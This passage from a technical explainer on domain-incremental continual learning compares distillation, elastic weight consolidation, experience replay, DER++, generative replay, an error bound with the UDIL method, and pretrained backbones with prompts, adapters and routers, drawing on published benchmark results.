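This is also its weakness, because matching the old answers on new images does not guarantee the same answers on old ones. In the two-weight model, for example, only B's input is available. B's label is 1 and the old model's answer is $-0.2$. If the two squared errors count equally, training settles on the midpoint, 0.4. The weights move along B's input as before but stop at $(0.4, 0)$, halfway along the unprotected path, where A's output is also 0.4. Both programs get the right label, but only because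 the model learned half as much, since the penalty contains no information about A's direction.

With real images, distillation works to the extent that the new images use the same features as the old ones. Li and Hoiem started from a network trained on ImageNet and added a second task. When that task used PASCAL VOC, a collection of similar everyday photographs, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.8 points with distillation and by 1.7 without it. When the second task was MNIST, accuracy fell by 7.3 points with distillation and 10.1 without. A network's outputs on handwritten digits give little information about how it should classify photographs of dogs. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues similarly write that distillation tends to work if the tasks' inputs share a structure, as natural images do, but that nothing guarantees the current inputs are suitable.

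Li and Hoiem gave each task its own output layer, so the new labels and the old answers applied to different output units. In domain-incremental learning, both apply to the same units and can conflict. If the January detector wrongly calls a February program benign, the label is "malicious" but the recorded answer is "benign", and the loss pushes the same two units in opposite directions. When the old answer is right, it matches the label and adds only the old detector's probability for each class.

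### The 2022 comparison

Van de Ven and colleagues ran the most complete side-by-side test of these methods, using the task-, domain- and class-incremental versions of Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. For Split MNIST, they trained the network on each digit pair for 2,000 steps of 128 images. For Split CIFAR-100, they trained it on each of ten groups of ten classes for 5,000 steps of 256 images, on top of convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. They kept the network and training procedure as similar as possible across methods, and chose hyperparameters such as $\lambda$ by grid search. They ran each Split MNIST experiment with 20 random seeds and each Split CIFAR-100 experiment with 10. The table shows mean final accuracy in per cent.

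| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| XdG: a different random subset of units for each task | 99.1 | – | – | 69.9 | – | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
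| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| FROMP: preserves outputs on stored examples | 99.1 | 84.9 | 77.4 | – | – | – |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Replay of generated features | 99.6 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
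| A-GEM: stored examples only limit each step | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| One generative model per class | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| iCaRL: nearest average of stored examples | – | – | 92.5 | – | – | 37.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

On the task-incremental version of Split MNIST, EWC closed 96% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training. On the domain-incremental version it closed 8%, a gain of 2.9 points that is hard to tell from noise because each of the two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On Split CIFAR-100 the figures were 86% and 11%, and the small domain-incremental gain was well outside the noise. Learning without forgetting was the best of the three methods that keep neither old examples nor a model to generate them, but it also left most of the gap open.

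Replaying stored examples worked far better than most other methods on both domain-incremental tests. The two methods that replayed generated data beat it on the digits but fell behind it on CIFAR-100, whose images are harder to generate.

### Why a task label makes the penalty work

In the task-incremental version, training on the fourth digit pair does not change the first pair's output weights, so only drift in the shared hidden layers can reduce accuracy on the first pair. That drift does limited damage, since even unprotected training ends at 84% accuracy. A penalty that slows the drift is enough, and the network can still learn the new pair through that pair's own output weights.

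In the domain-incremental version, learning the fourth pair requires changing the weights that feed the two shared output units, and those weights also hold the answers for the first three pairs. A strong penalty keeps the network from learning the new pair, and a weak one lets it forget the old pairs. Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC works mainly by keeping the layers nearest the output stable, but those layers have to change when the output is shared. A good compromise would have to change several weights together so that their effects on the old digits cancel, as in the two-weight model, and the diagonal scores cannot represent such a change.

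Another explanation is that the scores go out of date, because the algorithm calculates them at the old weights and the weights then change. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) attributes this view to earlier work on class-incremental learning, but objects that better estimates of the second derivatives have not solved the problem there. It argues that the problem is the form of the penalty, which cannot separate the part of a gradient that helps the new task from the part that harms the old ones. The paper's method filters out the harmful part before the weights change. It improved most on class-incremental tests but only matched the older penalties elsewhere. Part of the class-incremental failure does not occur in domain-incremental learning, because every domain contains every class and training therefore never pushes a whole class's probability towards zero.

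EWC did at first look successful on a domain-incremental problem. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on Permuted MNIST, where it kept accuracy on earlier shuffles high while the network learned new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting than with unprotected training on both Permuted and Rotated MNIST, though the network learned new versions slightly less well. The likely reason appears in the original experiments, which measured how far the importance scores for two versions overlapped. When only a small patch of pixels was shuffled, the two versions depended on much the same weights throughout the network. When most of the image was shuffled, the early layers used largely separate weights, while the layers near the output still served both. Unrelated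 inputs thus let the network store each domain in different weights, which a penalty on individual weights can protect. The output layer also has far less to relearn than in Split MNIST, because every version contains all ten digits.

### Better importance scores

Some of EWC's poor record may come from the way researchers compute $F$. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on task-incremental tests with 30 seeds each. The exact version averages over all classes, as in the formula above. Another version takes less computation because it uses only the correct class. A third takes even less and is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, which lets gradients of opposite sign cancel.

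On Split MNIST, the best score was about 99% whichever version was used. On the harder Split CIFAR-10, exact calculation reached 84.9% and the batch version 83.4%, compared with 69.5% with no protection. Exact calculation on just 500 examples reached 84.6% and took only 7% longer than unprotected training. The best $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper may be badly wrong. These differences do not explain the weak domain-incremental result from 2022, because that comparison already used the exact formula.

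Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify a different fault. In the version that uses only the correct class, the score of a weight leading to that class's output unit is proportional to $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the class. This factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. A well-trained network is confident about almost every example, so its most important weights get scores near zero. With the exact formula, the factor is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks more slowly and is still 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate if all the scores are too small, but not if they come mostly from the few examples that the network finds hard.

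Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of every output score while calculating $F$. This makes the network look badly wrong on the examples it knows best, so the weights those examples depend on get high importance. They report large gains over EWC and its variants on class-incremental image tests and on models that answer questions about images, but whether the change helps when the classes stay the same is an open question. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate $F$ with less computation, but tests it only in the task-incremental setting because EWC performs poorly in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings.

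### Tests on real changes of domain

Neri's experiments are the most thorough recent test of EWC on a natural domain-incremental problem. A detector must tell a live speaker from a recording that an attacker plays to a voice-controlled device. These two classes stay the same across four acoustic environments: outdoors, two indoor spaces and a moving car. Neri trained on the environments in all 24 possible orders, with five seeds per order, and measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where the detector misses attacks as often as it rejects genuine speakers.

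| | Final error, average | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 24.09% | 18.79 points |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 23.61% | 10.18 points |

EWC nearly halved forgetting but left the final error almost unchanged, and the half-point difference was not statistically significant. Final error is the error right after training plus the later increase, which in Neri's results was $10.1 + 14.0$ for fine-tuning and $16.4 + 7.2$ for EWC. The penalty therefore reduced forgetting by about seven points but raised the error right after training by about six. EWC did help when the car, the hardest environment, came last. The average final error was then about 28% with EWC and 32 to 33% with the other methods.

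*MILE* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a network that labels every pixel of a road scene and learns from three datasets, each from a different part of the world, one after another. EWC was only marginally better than fine-tuning. It ended at 59.9 on a 100-point scale of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 64.6 for joint training. Kong and colleagues suggest that such penalties disappoint partly because they fix a general importance in advance, without measuring which classes are drifting in which domains.

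These methods don't always save memory either. EWC must store an old value and an importance score for every weight, which takes about 3.8 megabytes for the Split MNIST network at four bytes a number. The replay method that beat it by 31 points stored at most 1,000 images of 784 bytes each, or about 0.8 megabytes.

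## How does replaying old examples work, and how much must be stored?

In the two-weight model, learning without forgetting left A's output at 0.4 because B's input carries no information about A's. Storing A's one program and training on both programs would have fixed this, since it leads to the weights $(1, 0)$, which give the right output for each. Real domains contain thousands of examples, and a developer may be unable to store or retrain on all of them. *Experience replay* keeps a sample of the old examples and mixes it into training on each new domain.

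### The algorithm

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, used a version that fits in a few lines. The memory, or *buffer*, has room for $M$ examples. At every training step the algorithm

1. draws 10 examples from the current domain and 10 at random from the buffer,
2. takes one gradient step on all 20 together, and
3. decides which of the new examples to put in the buffer.

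The simplest rule for filling the buffer is *reservoir sampling*. The first $M$ examples all go in. After that, example number $n$ enters with probability $M/n$ and overwrites a random one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. Suppose this held after $n-1$ examples. An old example was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$, and the newcomer overwrites it with probability $M/n \times 1/M = 1/n$, so it is still there with probability

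$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}.$$

The rule works without knowing the domain boundaries or the length of the stream. It gives each domain a share of the buffer in proportion to the domain's size. Shi and Wang instead give each of $t$ domains an equal quota of $M/t$ and discard random old examples after each domain to make room. This requires knowing the boundaries but keeps a small domain from disappearing from the buffer.

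If the buffer is tiny, random selection can leave it with no examples of some classes in some domains. When 200 stored images cover 20 domains of ten digits, each combination of domain and digit has one image on average, but about 37% of the combinations have none by chance. Chaudhry and colleagues found reservoir sampling the best rule overall, except with fewer than three examples per class, where rules that guarantee each class a place did better. On Split CIFAR with one example per class, reservoir sampling was 3.5 points behind a rule that stores the examples nearest to cluster centres. Two other balanced rules, one of which just keeps the latest examples of each class, came within half a point of the cluster-centre rule, so balance mattered much more than careful selection. Split CIFAR, like two of their other three benchmarks, brings new classes at each stage, and the network received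 the task label at test time. In domain-incremental learning every domain contains every class, so the buffer is unlikely to lose a class entirely, but it can lose all the examples of a class from one domain.

The *replay weight* $\beta$ sets how much the old examples count:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta).$$

Using equal numbers of old and new examples in each batch amounts to $\beta = 1$. During the tenth domain, the nine old domains together then count as much as the new one, so each counts a ninth as much. If the goal is equal accuracy on all domains, $\beta$ should be $t - 1$. Shi and Wang point out that doing this by changing the batch requires $t-1$ times as many old examples as new ones, or 90 for every 10 in the tenth domain. Raising $\beta$ instead takes no extra time, but it magnifies the noise in a small sample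 of old examples.

Another common procedure is to merge the buffer into the new dataset and draw batches uniformly from the result. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) does this and says it mirrors the balance of joint training, which is true only when the buffer is large. With 10,000 new examples and 400 stored ones, an average of 3.8% of each batch is old, compared with 80% in joint training on five equal domains.

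### Why a few examples go a long way

Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network can train on the same handful of images thousands of times and still learn something general about the old domain. Storing a single example per class raised average accuracy by 7 to 17 points across four benchmarks. On Split CIFAR, the gain over methods with no memory was 15 points with one example per class and about 28 with thirteen, and accuracy was still rising at that size. They argue that the data of later tasks act as a regulariser, because the network must fit the stored images and a large amount of new data at once.

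A-GEM, one of the methods in the 2022 comparison, uses stored examples to constrain training on new data rather than training on them directly. If a step on the new data would raise the loss on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the part of the step that does. It scored 1.7 points below plain replay with one stored example per class and more than 5 points below with thirteen. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, it underfits the old data.

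Replay may also need few examples because learning something is usually harder than retaining it, as van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter. They also mention a suggestion from cognitive science that only old data similar to the new data need replaying, since unrelated items interfere little with each other. This fits the angle formula, which gives no forgetting between inputs at right angles.

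### Storing the old outputs as well

A stored label records only that an image is a 2. The network's scores for the same image also record that it looks somewhat like a 3. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed storing the scores too. Their method, DER++, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z' - h_\theta(x')\rVert^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y'', h_\theta(x''))\big],$$

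where $h_\theta(x)$ is the list of scores for $x$, $z'$ is the list that the network produced when $x'$ entered the buffer, and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a label. The algorithm draws $x'$ and $x''$ from the buffer separately, and 0.5 is a safe value for both weights. For MNIST, ten scores at four bytes each add 40 bytes to an image of 784.

Unlike learning without forgetting, DER++ distills on old inputs. The stored scores can be wrong, however, because when a new domain begins, the network still interprets images as if they came from the previous domain, and reservoir sampling may save the resulting errors. The label term is meant to correct them. DER is the same method without that term.

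Buzzega and colleagues tested both on Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST, each with 20 domains, using a network with two 100-unit layers and a single pass through the data. The table shows final accuracy in per cent for three buffer sizes.

| Method | Permuted, 200 | Permuted, 500 | Permuted, 5,120 | Rotated, 200 | Rotated, 500 | Rotated, 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 72.4 | 80.6 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
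| GSS: chooses examples by their gradients | 63.7 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| DER++ | 83.6 | 88.2 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

Sequential fine-tuning reached 40.7% on Permuted MNIST and 67.7% on Rotated MNIST, while joint training reached 94.3% and 95.8%. DER++ closes most of that gap with a buffer of 200 images, about one in every 6,000. Enlarging the buffer further brings diminishing returns. On Rotated MNIST, a buffer 26 times as large added only four percentage points. Buzzega and colleagues argue that stored scores help most in domain-incremental learning because similarities between classes persist when the domain changes.

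They also call the gap between their methods and weight penalties unbridgeable. This is true of DER++ but not of replay in general, since an online form of elastic weight consolidation reached 75.8% on Permuted MNIST with no stored images, ahead of experience replay with 200. GSS, which selects examples with some care, did worse than random selection at every buffer size and was far slower than DER++, at 0.73 examples a second against 3.71.

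### Generating old examples instead of storing them

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the buffer with a *generator*, a second network that learns to produce images like those it was trained on. Before domain $t$, the old generator $G_{t-1}$ produces images and the old classifier $S_{\text{old}}$ labels them. The new classifier $S_\theta$ then minimises

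$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_t}\big[\ell(y, S_\theta(x))\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{t-1}}\big[\ell(S_{\text{old}}(x'), S_\theta(x'))\big],$$

where $r$ is the share of real data. A new generator trains on the same mixture of real and generated images and takes over from the old one, so the storage needed does not grow with the number of domains.

Replaying generated images would be equivalent to replaying the real ones if the generator were perfect, and on simple data it comes close. Shin and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and then on photographs of house numbers, and also in the opposite order. With the old classifier supplying the labels in both cases, generated images preserved accuracy on the first domain as well as real old images did. They also trained a chain of five networks on MNIST, where each after the first learned only from its predecessor's output.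 Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56% over the chain.

Replaying generated images works poorly on harder datasets. In the 2022 comparison, it worked well on the domain version of Split MNIST but barely beat sequential fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100. In *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018) found workable combinations for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but training generators in sequence on CIFAR-10 was unstable.

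Replaying generated images is difficult partly because producing a convincing photograph is harder than classifying one. The generator is also a network trained in stages, so it forgets too, and it learns earlier domains from its own output. During the tenth stage, the images that stand in for domain 1 come from a generator eight copies removed from the one trained on the real data, and each copy inherits the errors of the last. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) analyses the statistics of this loop and raises concerns about models that keep training on an internet with a growing share of synthetic data.

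Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, make far better pictures but still degrade when trained repeatedly on their own output. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the denoising steps drift as training continues. *Generative distillation* counters this by training the new model to match the old one's prediction at every step, instead of learning only from its finished images. In *Trajectory Replay* (2026), after five stages of Fashion-MNIST, plain diffusion replay scored 184.9 and generative distillation scored 25.5 (lower is better).

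Replaying generated features instead of whole images can remove the need to generate realistic images. This did better in the 2022 comparison, but on CIFAR-100 it still did worse than replaying stored images. Van de Ven and colleagues warn in their 2024 chapter that feature replay needs some pretraining to work well.

Generated examples can be wrong in principle in deepfake detection, a domain-incremental problem where a detector sorts faces into real and fake while the forgery methods change. Any "real" face that a generator supplies is a fake. In *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried four generators with similar image quality. Detection suffered when the replay generator resembled the forgery method, because the detector saw similar traces labelled "fake" in one set of images and "real" in the other. The detector stayed accurate when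 the generator was dissimilar. Generated fake faces did little harm in either case. The paper's remedy is to rely less on the label "real", and more on keeping replayed real and fake faces apart, when the average features of the replayed real faces are close to those of the new fakes.

### An error bound for learning with memory

Replay on labels, replay on old outputs and distillation on new data look like rival methods. Shi and Wang derived a single inequality that contains all three, for two-class problems. Let $\varepsilon_i(h)$ be the error of classifier $h$ in domain $i$, let $H$ be the old model, saved before training on domain $t$ began, and let $\varepsilon_i(h, H)$ be the share of domain $i$'s inputs on which $h$ and $H$ disagree. The aim is a small total error over all $t$ domains. The new domain has plenty of data. For an old domain $i$, there are three ways to limit $\varepsilon_i(h)$:

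- **Error on stored examples.** Measure how often $h$ gets domain $i$'s stored examples wrong.
- **Disagreement on stored examples.** If $h$ is wrong about an input, then either it disagrees with $H$ or $H$ is wrong too, so $\varepsilon_i(h) \le \varepsilon_i(h, H) + \varepsilon_i(H)$.
- **Disagreement on new data.** Measure the disagreement in domain $t$ instead, and add a correction for the distance between the domains: $\varepsilon_i(h) \le \varepsilon_t(h, H) + \tfrac12 d(\mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{D}_t) + \varepsilon_i(H)$.

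The distance asks how differently two classifiers could behave in the two domains. Take any pair $h, h'$ from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers the network can represent, and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The distance is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$d(\mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{D}_t) = 2\sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

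The distance ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the old malware detector is wrong about 4% of January's programs, the new one disagrees with it on 3% of February's, and the distance is 0.1. The new detector's error on January's programs is then at most $3 + 5 + 4 = 12$ per cent, where the 5 is half the distance written as a percentage. Measuring the 3% doesn't require any January programs.

Shi and Wang blend the three limits with weights $\gamma_i$ for error on stored examples, $\alpha_i$ for disagreement on stored examples and $\beta_i$ for disagreement on new data, which add up to 1 for each old domain. (This $\beta_i$ is not the replay weight.) With a hat marking a quantity measured on the available examples, the bound is

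$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_t(h) + \sum_{i<t}\Big[\gamma_i\hat\varepsilon_i(h) + \alpha_i\hat\varepsilon_i(h,H) + \beta_i\Big(\hat\varepsilon_t(h,H) + \tfrac12 d(\mathcal{D}_i,\mathcal{D}_t)\Big) + (\alpha_i+\beta_i)\,\varepsilon_i(H)\Big] + \sqrt{QK},$$

$$Q = \frac{(1+\sum_{i<t}\beta_i)^2}{N_t} + \sum_{i<t}\frac{(\alpha_i+\gamma_i)^2}{\tilde N_i}.$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of new examples and $\tilde N_i$ is the number stored from domain $i$. The factor $K$ is larger for more flexible classifiers, and the inequality holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

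Particular choices of weights reproduce the familiar methods, under conditions on how strongly each one counts the past:

| Method | Error on stored examples, $\gamma$ | Disagreement on stored examples, $\alpha$ | Disagreement on new data, $\beta$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 0 | 0 | 1 | distillation weight of $t-1$ |
| Experience replay | 1 | 0 | 0 | $t-1$ times as many old as new examples per step |
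| DER++ | ½ | ½ | 0 | the same as for experience replay |

Researchers seldom meet the conditions for replay, as the ten-and-ten batches above show. DER++ also fits the theory only loosely because its stored scores come from many points in training, whereas the theory assumes a single old model. Still, the table shows that only experience replay avoids the term $\varepsilon_i(H)$, so only it can correct the old model's mistakes. Learning without forgetting needs no stored examples, but every difference between domains counts against it.

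### The price of a small buffer

Suppose the fifth domain brings 10,000 examples and the buffer holds 100 from each of the four earlier ones. For experience replay,

$$Q = \frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{4}{100} = 0.0401.$$

If the developer had kept all 10,000 examples of every domain, $Q$ would be $5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$. With the small buffer, $Q$ is 80 times larger, so the square-root term is about nine times larger. Nearly all of this $Q$ comes from the old domains, so more new data would barely help. Learning without forgetting has $Q = 5^2/10{,}000 = 0.0025$, so its square-root term is a quarter of the one for replay with the small buffer, which gives it an advantage when domains are close together.

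If a buffer of $M$ examples is split evenly among $t-1$ old domains, the old part of $Q$ is $(t-1)^2/M$. Its square root grows in proportion to the number of old domains, and so does the number of errors in the sum, which keeps the uncertainty per domain at roughly $\sqrt{K/M}$. By this measure, a fixed buffer can estimate the average error about equally well as domains are added, though its estimate for any single domain gets worse. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the storage.

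### What the bound proves

An upper bound limits how high the error can be but doesn't predict it, and here the limit is usually too high to be informative. For a very simple family of classifiers, with a flexibility (VC dimension) of 10, and 100 stored examples per domain, the square-root term alone is about 5.4 at 95% confidence. That exceeds 5, the highest possible sum of five error rates. With all the data kept, the term would be 0.65, or 13 percentage points per domain. It is larger still for neural networks, which are far more flexible.

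Shi and Wang's own method, UDIL, adjusts the weights during training to minimize the bound. They prove that the result is never looser than the bound with fixed weights, which is true of any minimum, but a method with a lower bound can still have a higher error. The proof also covers only weights chosen in advance, while UDIL chooses them after seeing the data. It assumes that the stored examples are a random sample, which rules out choosing them selectively, as Shi and Wang acknowledge. The bound is best read as a well-motivated way to design a loss function, and the case for that design rests on experiments.

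### The experiments

UDIL starts with each weight at one third. To shrink the distance between domains, it also trains the network to make an input's domain hard for a second network to identify. Shi and Wang compared it with nine other methods on four sequences, with three random seeds each. One sequence, HD-Balls, is an artificial two-class problem with 20 clusters of 2,000 points in 100 dimensions. The two MNIST sequences have 20 domains each. For the fourth, CORe50, they held back a fifth of the images from all 11 recording sessions so every domain had its own test set. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

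| Sequence | Stored examples | Learning without forgetting | Experience replay | DER++ | UDIL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-Balls | 400 | 51.5 | 82.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| Permuted MNIST | 200 | 73.5 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 96.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | 400 | 73.5 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 96.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | 800 | 73.5 | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 200 | 54.7 | 69.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 97.2 |
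| Rotated MNIST | 400 | 54.7 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 97.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 800 | 54.7 | 81.9 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 97.2 |
| CORe50 | 500 | 31.7 | 66.6 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 99.1 |
| CORe50 | 1,000 | 31.7 | 73.0 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 99.1 |

UDIL helps most when memory is scarcest, as the theory suggests, and DER++ matches or overtakes it as the buffer grows. The largest gain, six points, came on Rotated MNIST with a buffer of 200 images, where the weight on new data was high and neighbouring domains are alike. UDIL gained little on Permuted MNIST, where no domain resembles another. But UDIL also includes two extra losses outside the bound, and it typically needs more passes through the data than its rivals. The experiments therefore support UDIL as a whole more than the idea of adaptive weights.

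On CORe50, the only natural sequence of the four, a buffer of 1,000 images holds about 1% of the training data. Replaying those images raised accuracy from 32% without protection to 88%, but joint training reached 99%. That 11-point gap may matter a great deal to a user.

Results on Rotated MNIST also depend on the order of the angles. Buzzega and colleagues gave each domain a random angle, while Shi and Wang increased the angle by about nine degrees at a time. Fine-tuning reached a final accuracy of 67.7% with random angles and 47.8% with steadily increasing ones. Experience replay with 200 stored images reached 85.0% and 69.6%, respectively. The two studies also used different networks, but the lower accuracy with gradual rotation agrees with the theory of Evron and colleagues, in which the risk of forgetting comes from sequences where neighbouring tasks are similar. A buffer that is large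 enough for shuffled domains may be too small when the domains change gradually.

### Storage against computing time

Results from other settings broadly support the view that small buffers work well and that the best rule for filling them varies. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained game-playing agents on 900 million frames and found little difference between buffers of 450 million and 50 million. A buffer of 5 million, about one frame in 200, allowed some forgetting. *H2C* (2025), on predicting the paths of road users, varied the buffer from 500 to 4,000 batches. DER's results hardly changed. On one measure, GSS had more forgetting than DER and A-GEM with the two smaller buffers but less than either with the largest, so careful selection may help once the buffer is large enough.

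The number of stored images can be a misleading measure of how much memory a method needs. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 in *Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025), two methods each stored 2,000 images. One used 301 megabytes in total, while the other used 634 megabytes because it also stored four frozen copies of its feature network.

*Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) separates the storage replay needs, which grows with the size of the buffer, from the time per step, which depends on how many old examples each step replays. A company can therefore keep a million old programs and replay ten at a time. Chaudhry and colleagues call the extra time negligible on a modern graphics processor, which handles 20 examples almost as fast as 10. The difference was much larger on a single processor thread, where *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) timed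 one run of Split MNIST at 8.6 minutes with interleaved replay and 1.0 without. If every old domain is to count as much as the new one, the number of replayed examples has to rise with each domain, until replay takes about as much computation as joint training.

Some researchers think heavy replay no longer counts as continual learning. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) found that accuracy improved when 80 stored examples accompanied every five new ones, but set the result aside because 94% of each update was then old data. Limiting replay in this way is fair when comparing algorithms, but a company that wants a working detector has no reason to do so. Storage is cheap enough that time is usually the more important limit, as the experiments by Prabhu and colleagues with a fixed computing budget suggest.

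### Privacy

Privacy can be a reason not to store old examples even when storage is affordable. Shin and colleagues proposed generative replay, which uses generated examples in place of stored ones, partly for cases where developers may not keep past data. Shen and colleagues list privacy and security risks among the reasons not to store faces. Verma and colleagues, who compared methods that learn from medical images without storing examples, note that generators take a long time to train and may struggle with complex data. Generative replay may therefore work poorly on hospital scans, which are complex and where an alternative to storage is most needed.

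It is also unclear how much privacy a generator provides. A generator good enough to replace the stored faces may reproduce some of them. Deleting a particular example is easier with a buffer. If a patient asks a hospital to erase a scan, the hospital can find it in the buffer and delete it, but nobody can identify which of a generator's weights hold it. With either method, the scan has already influenced the classifier, and deleting the stored copy does not undo that. A rule that forbids keeping the data rules out a buffer of any size.

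## Does a large pretrained model solve the problem?

A hospital that may not keep old data can still keep old parameters. Much recent work on domain-incremental learning starts from a large network, the *backbone*, already trained on millions of images, and freezes its weights so that training on later domains cannot damage them. The developer then adds a small number of new parameters for each domain and decides which of them to use for a given input. On the usual image benchmarks, this cuts forgetting to a few percentage points, as long as the new parameters for different domains stay separate.

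The usual backbone is a *vision transformer*. It cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a *token*, a list of 768 numbers. One extra token, the class token, becomes the feature vector for the whole image. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, where a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each one. The version in most of the experiments below has 86 million weights and was pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

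### Prompts and adapters

A *prompt* is a handful of extra tokens, learned in training, that join the image's own tokens inside a block. The block's weights stay the same, but its output changes because the image tokens now draw on the prompt as well. An *adapter* is a small trainable layer that corrects the tokens as they leave a block. In the version that Oh and colleagues use, a token $u$ becomes

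$$u + U\,\mathrm{GELU}(D\,\mathrm{LN}(u)).$$

LN rescales the token, the matrix $D$ compresses its 768 numbers to 32, GELU is a fixed nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the 32 numbers back to 768. $U$ starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Adapters after seven of the blocks have about 344,000 weights in total ($2 \times 32 \times 768 \times 7$), or 0.4% of the backbone. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a related method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

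Adapters seem to be more powerful than prompts. Removing the adapters from Oh and colleagues' method lowered final accuracy on the fake-image benchmark CDDB-Hard by 4.4 points, while removing only the prompts changed it by less than a quarter of a point. Many methods keep a pool of prompts and weight them by how well each one matches the image, but in this case the weights barely varied, so every image received practically the same prompt.

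### Shared additions or separate experts

The simplest design trains one set of additions on every domain in turn. CODA-Prompt, for example, has one pool of prompts and one classification layer, and both keep changing. Other methods train a new *expert* for each domain and freeze it when the domain ends. S-iPrompt, the image-only form of a method called S-Prompts, gives each expert one prompt and its own classification layer. SOYO also gives it adapters after all twelve blocks. Because test images carry no domain label, a *router* $\rho$ has to choose an expert for each one. If $h_e(x)$ is the answer of expert $e$, the system returns

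$$\hat{y}(x) = h_{\rho(x)}(x).$$

Oh and colleagues tested both designs, CODA-Prompt and SOYO, on DomainNet's six domains. Accuracy measured right after training on each domain averaged 71.3% for CODA-Prompt and 71.0% for SOYO. By the end of the sequence, CODA-Prompt's average had fallen to 50.6%, and SOYO's only to 69.9%. CODA-Prompt lost the most on quick line drawings, falling from 68.4% to 21.2%. Freezing the backbone is therefore not enough, because the trainable additions still forget if training on every domain changes them.

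### How a router finds the expert

Recognising the domain is a class-incremental problem, but a frozen backbone makes it easier. Its features for a given input do not change, so a router can store one average feature vector per domain and never revise it.

The router that Oh and colleagues use needs no training. It runs the image through the backbone without any additions, takes the feature vector $z(x)$ scaled to length one, and picks

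$$\rho(x) = \arg\min_e\,(z(x) - \mu_e)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x) - \mu_e),$$

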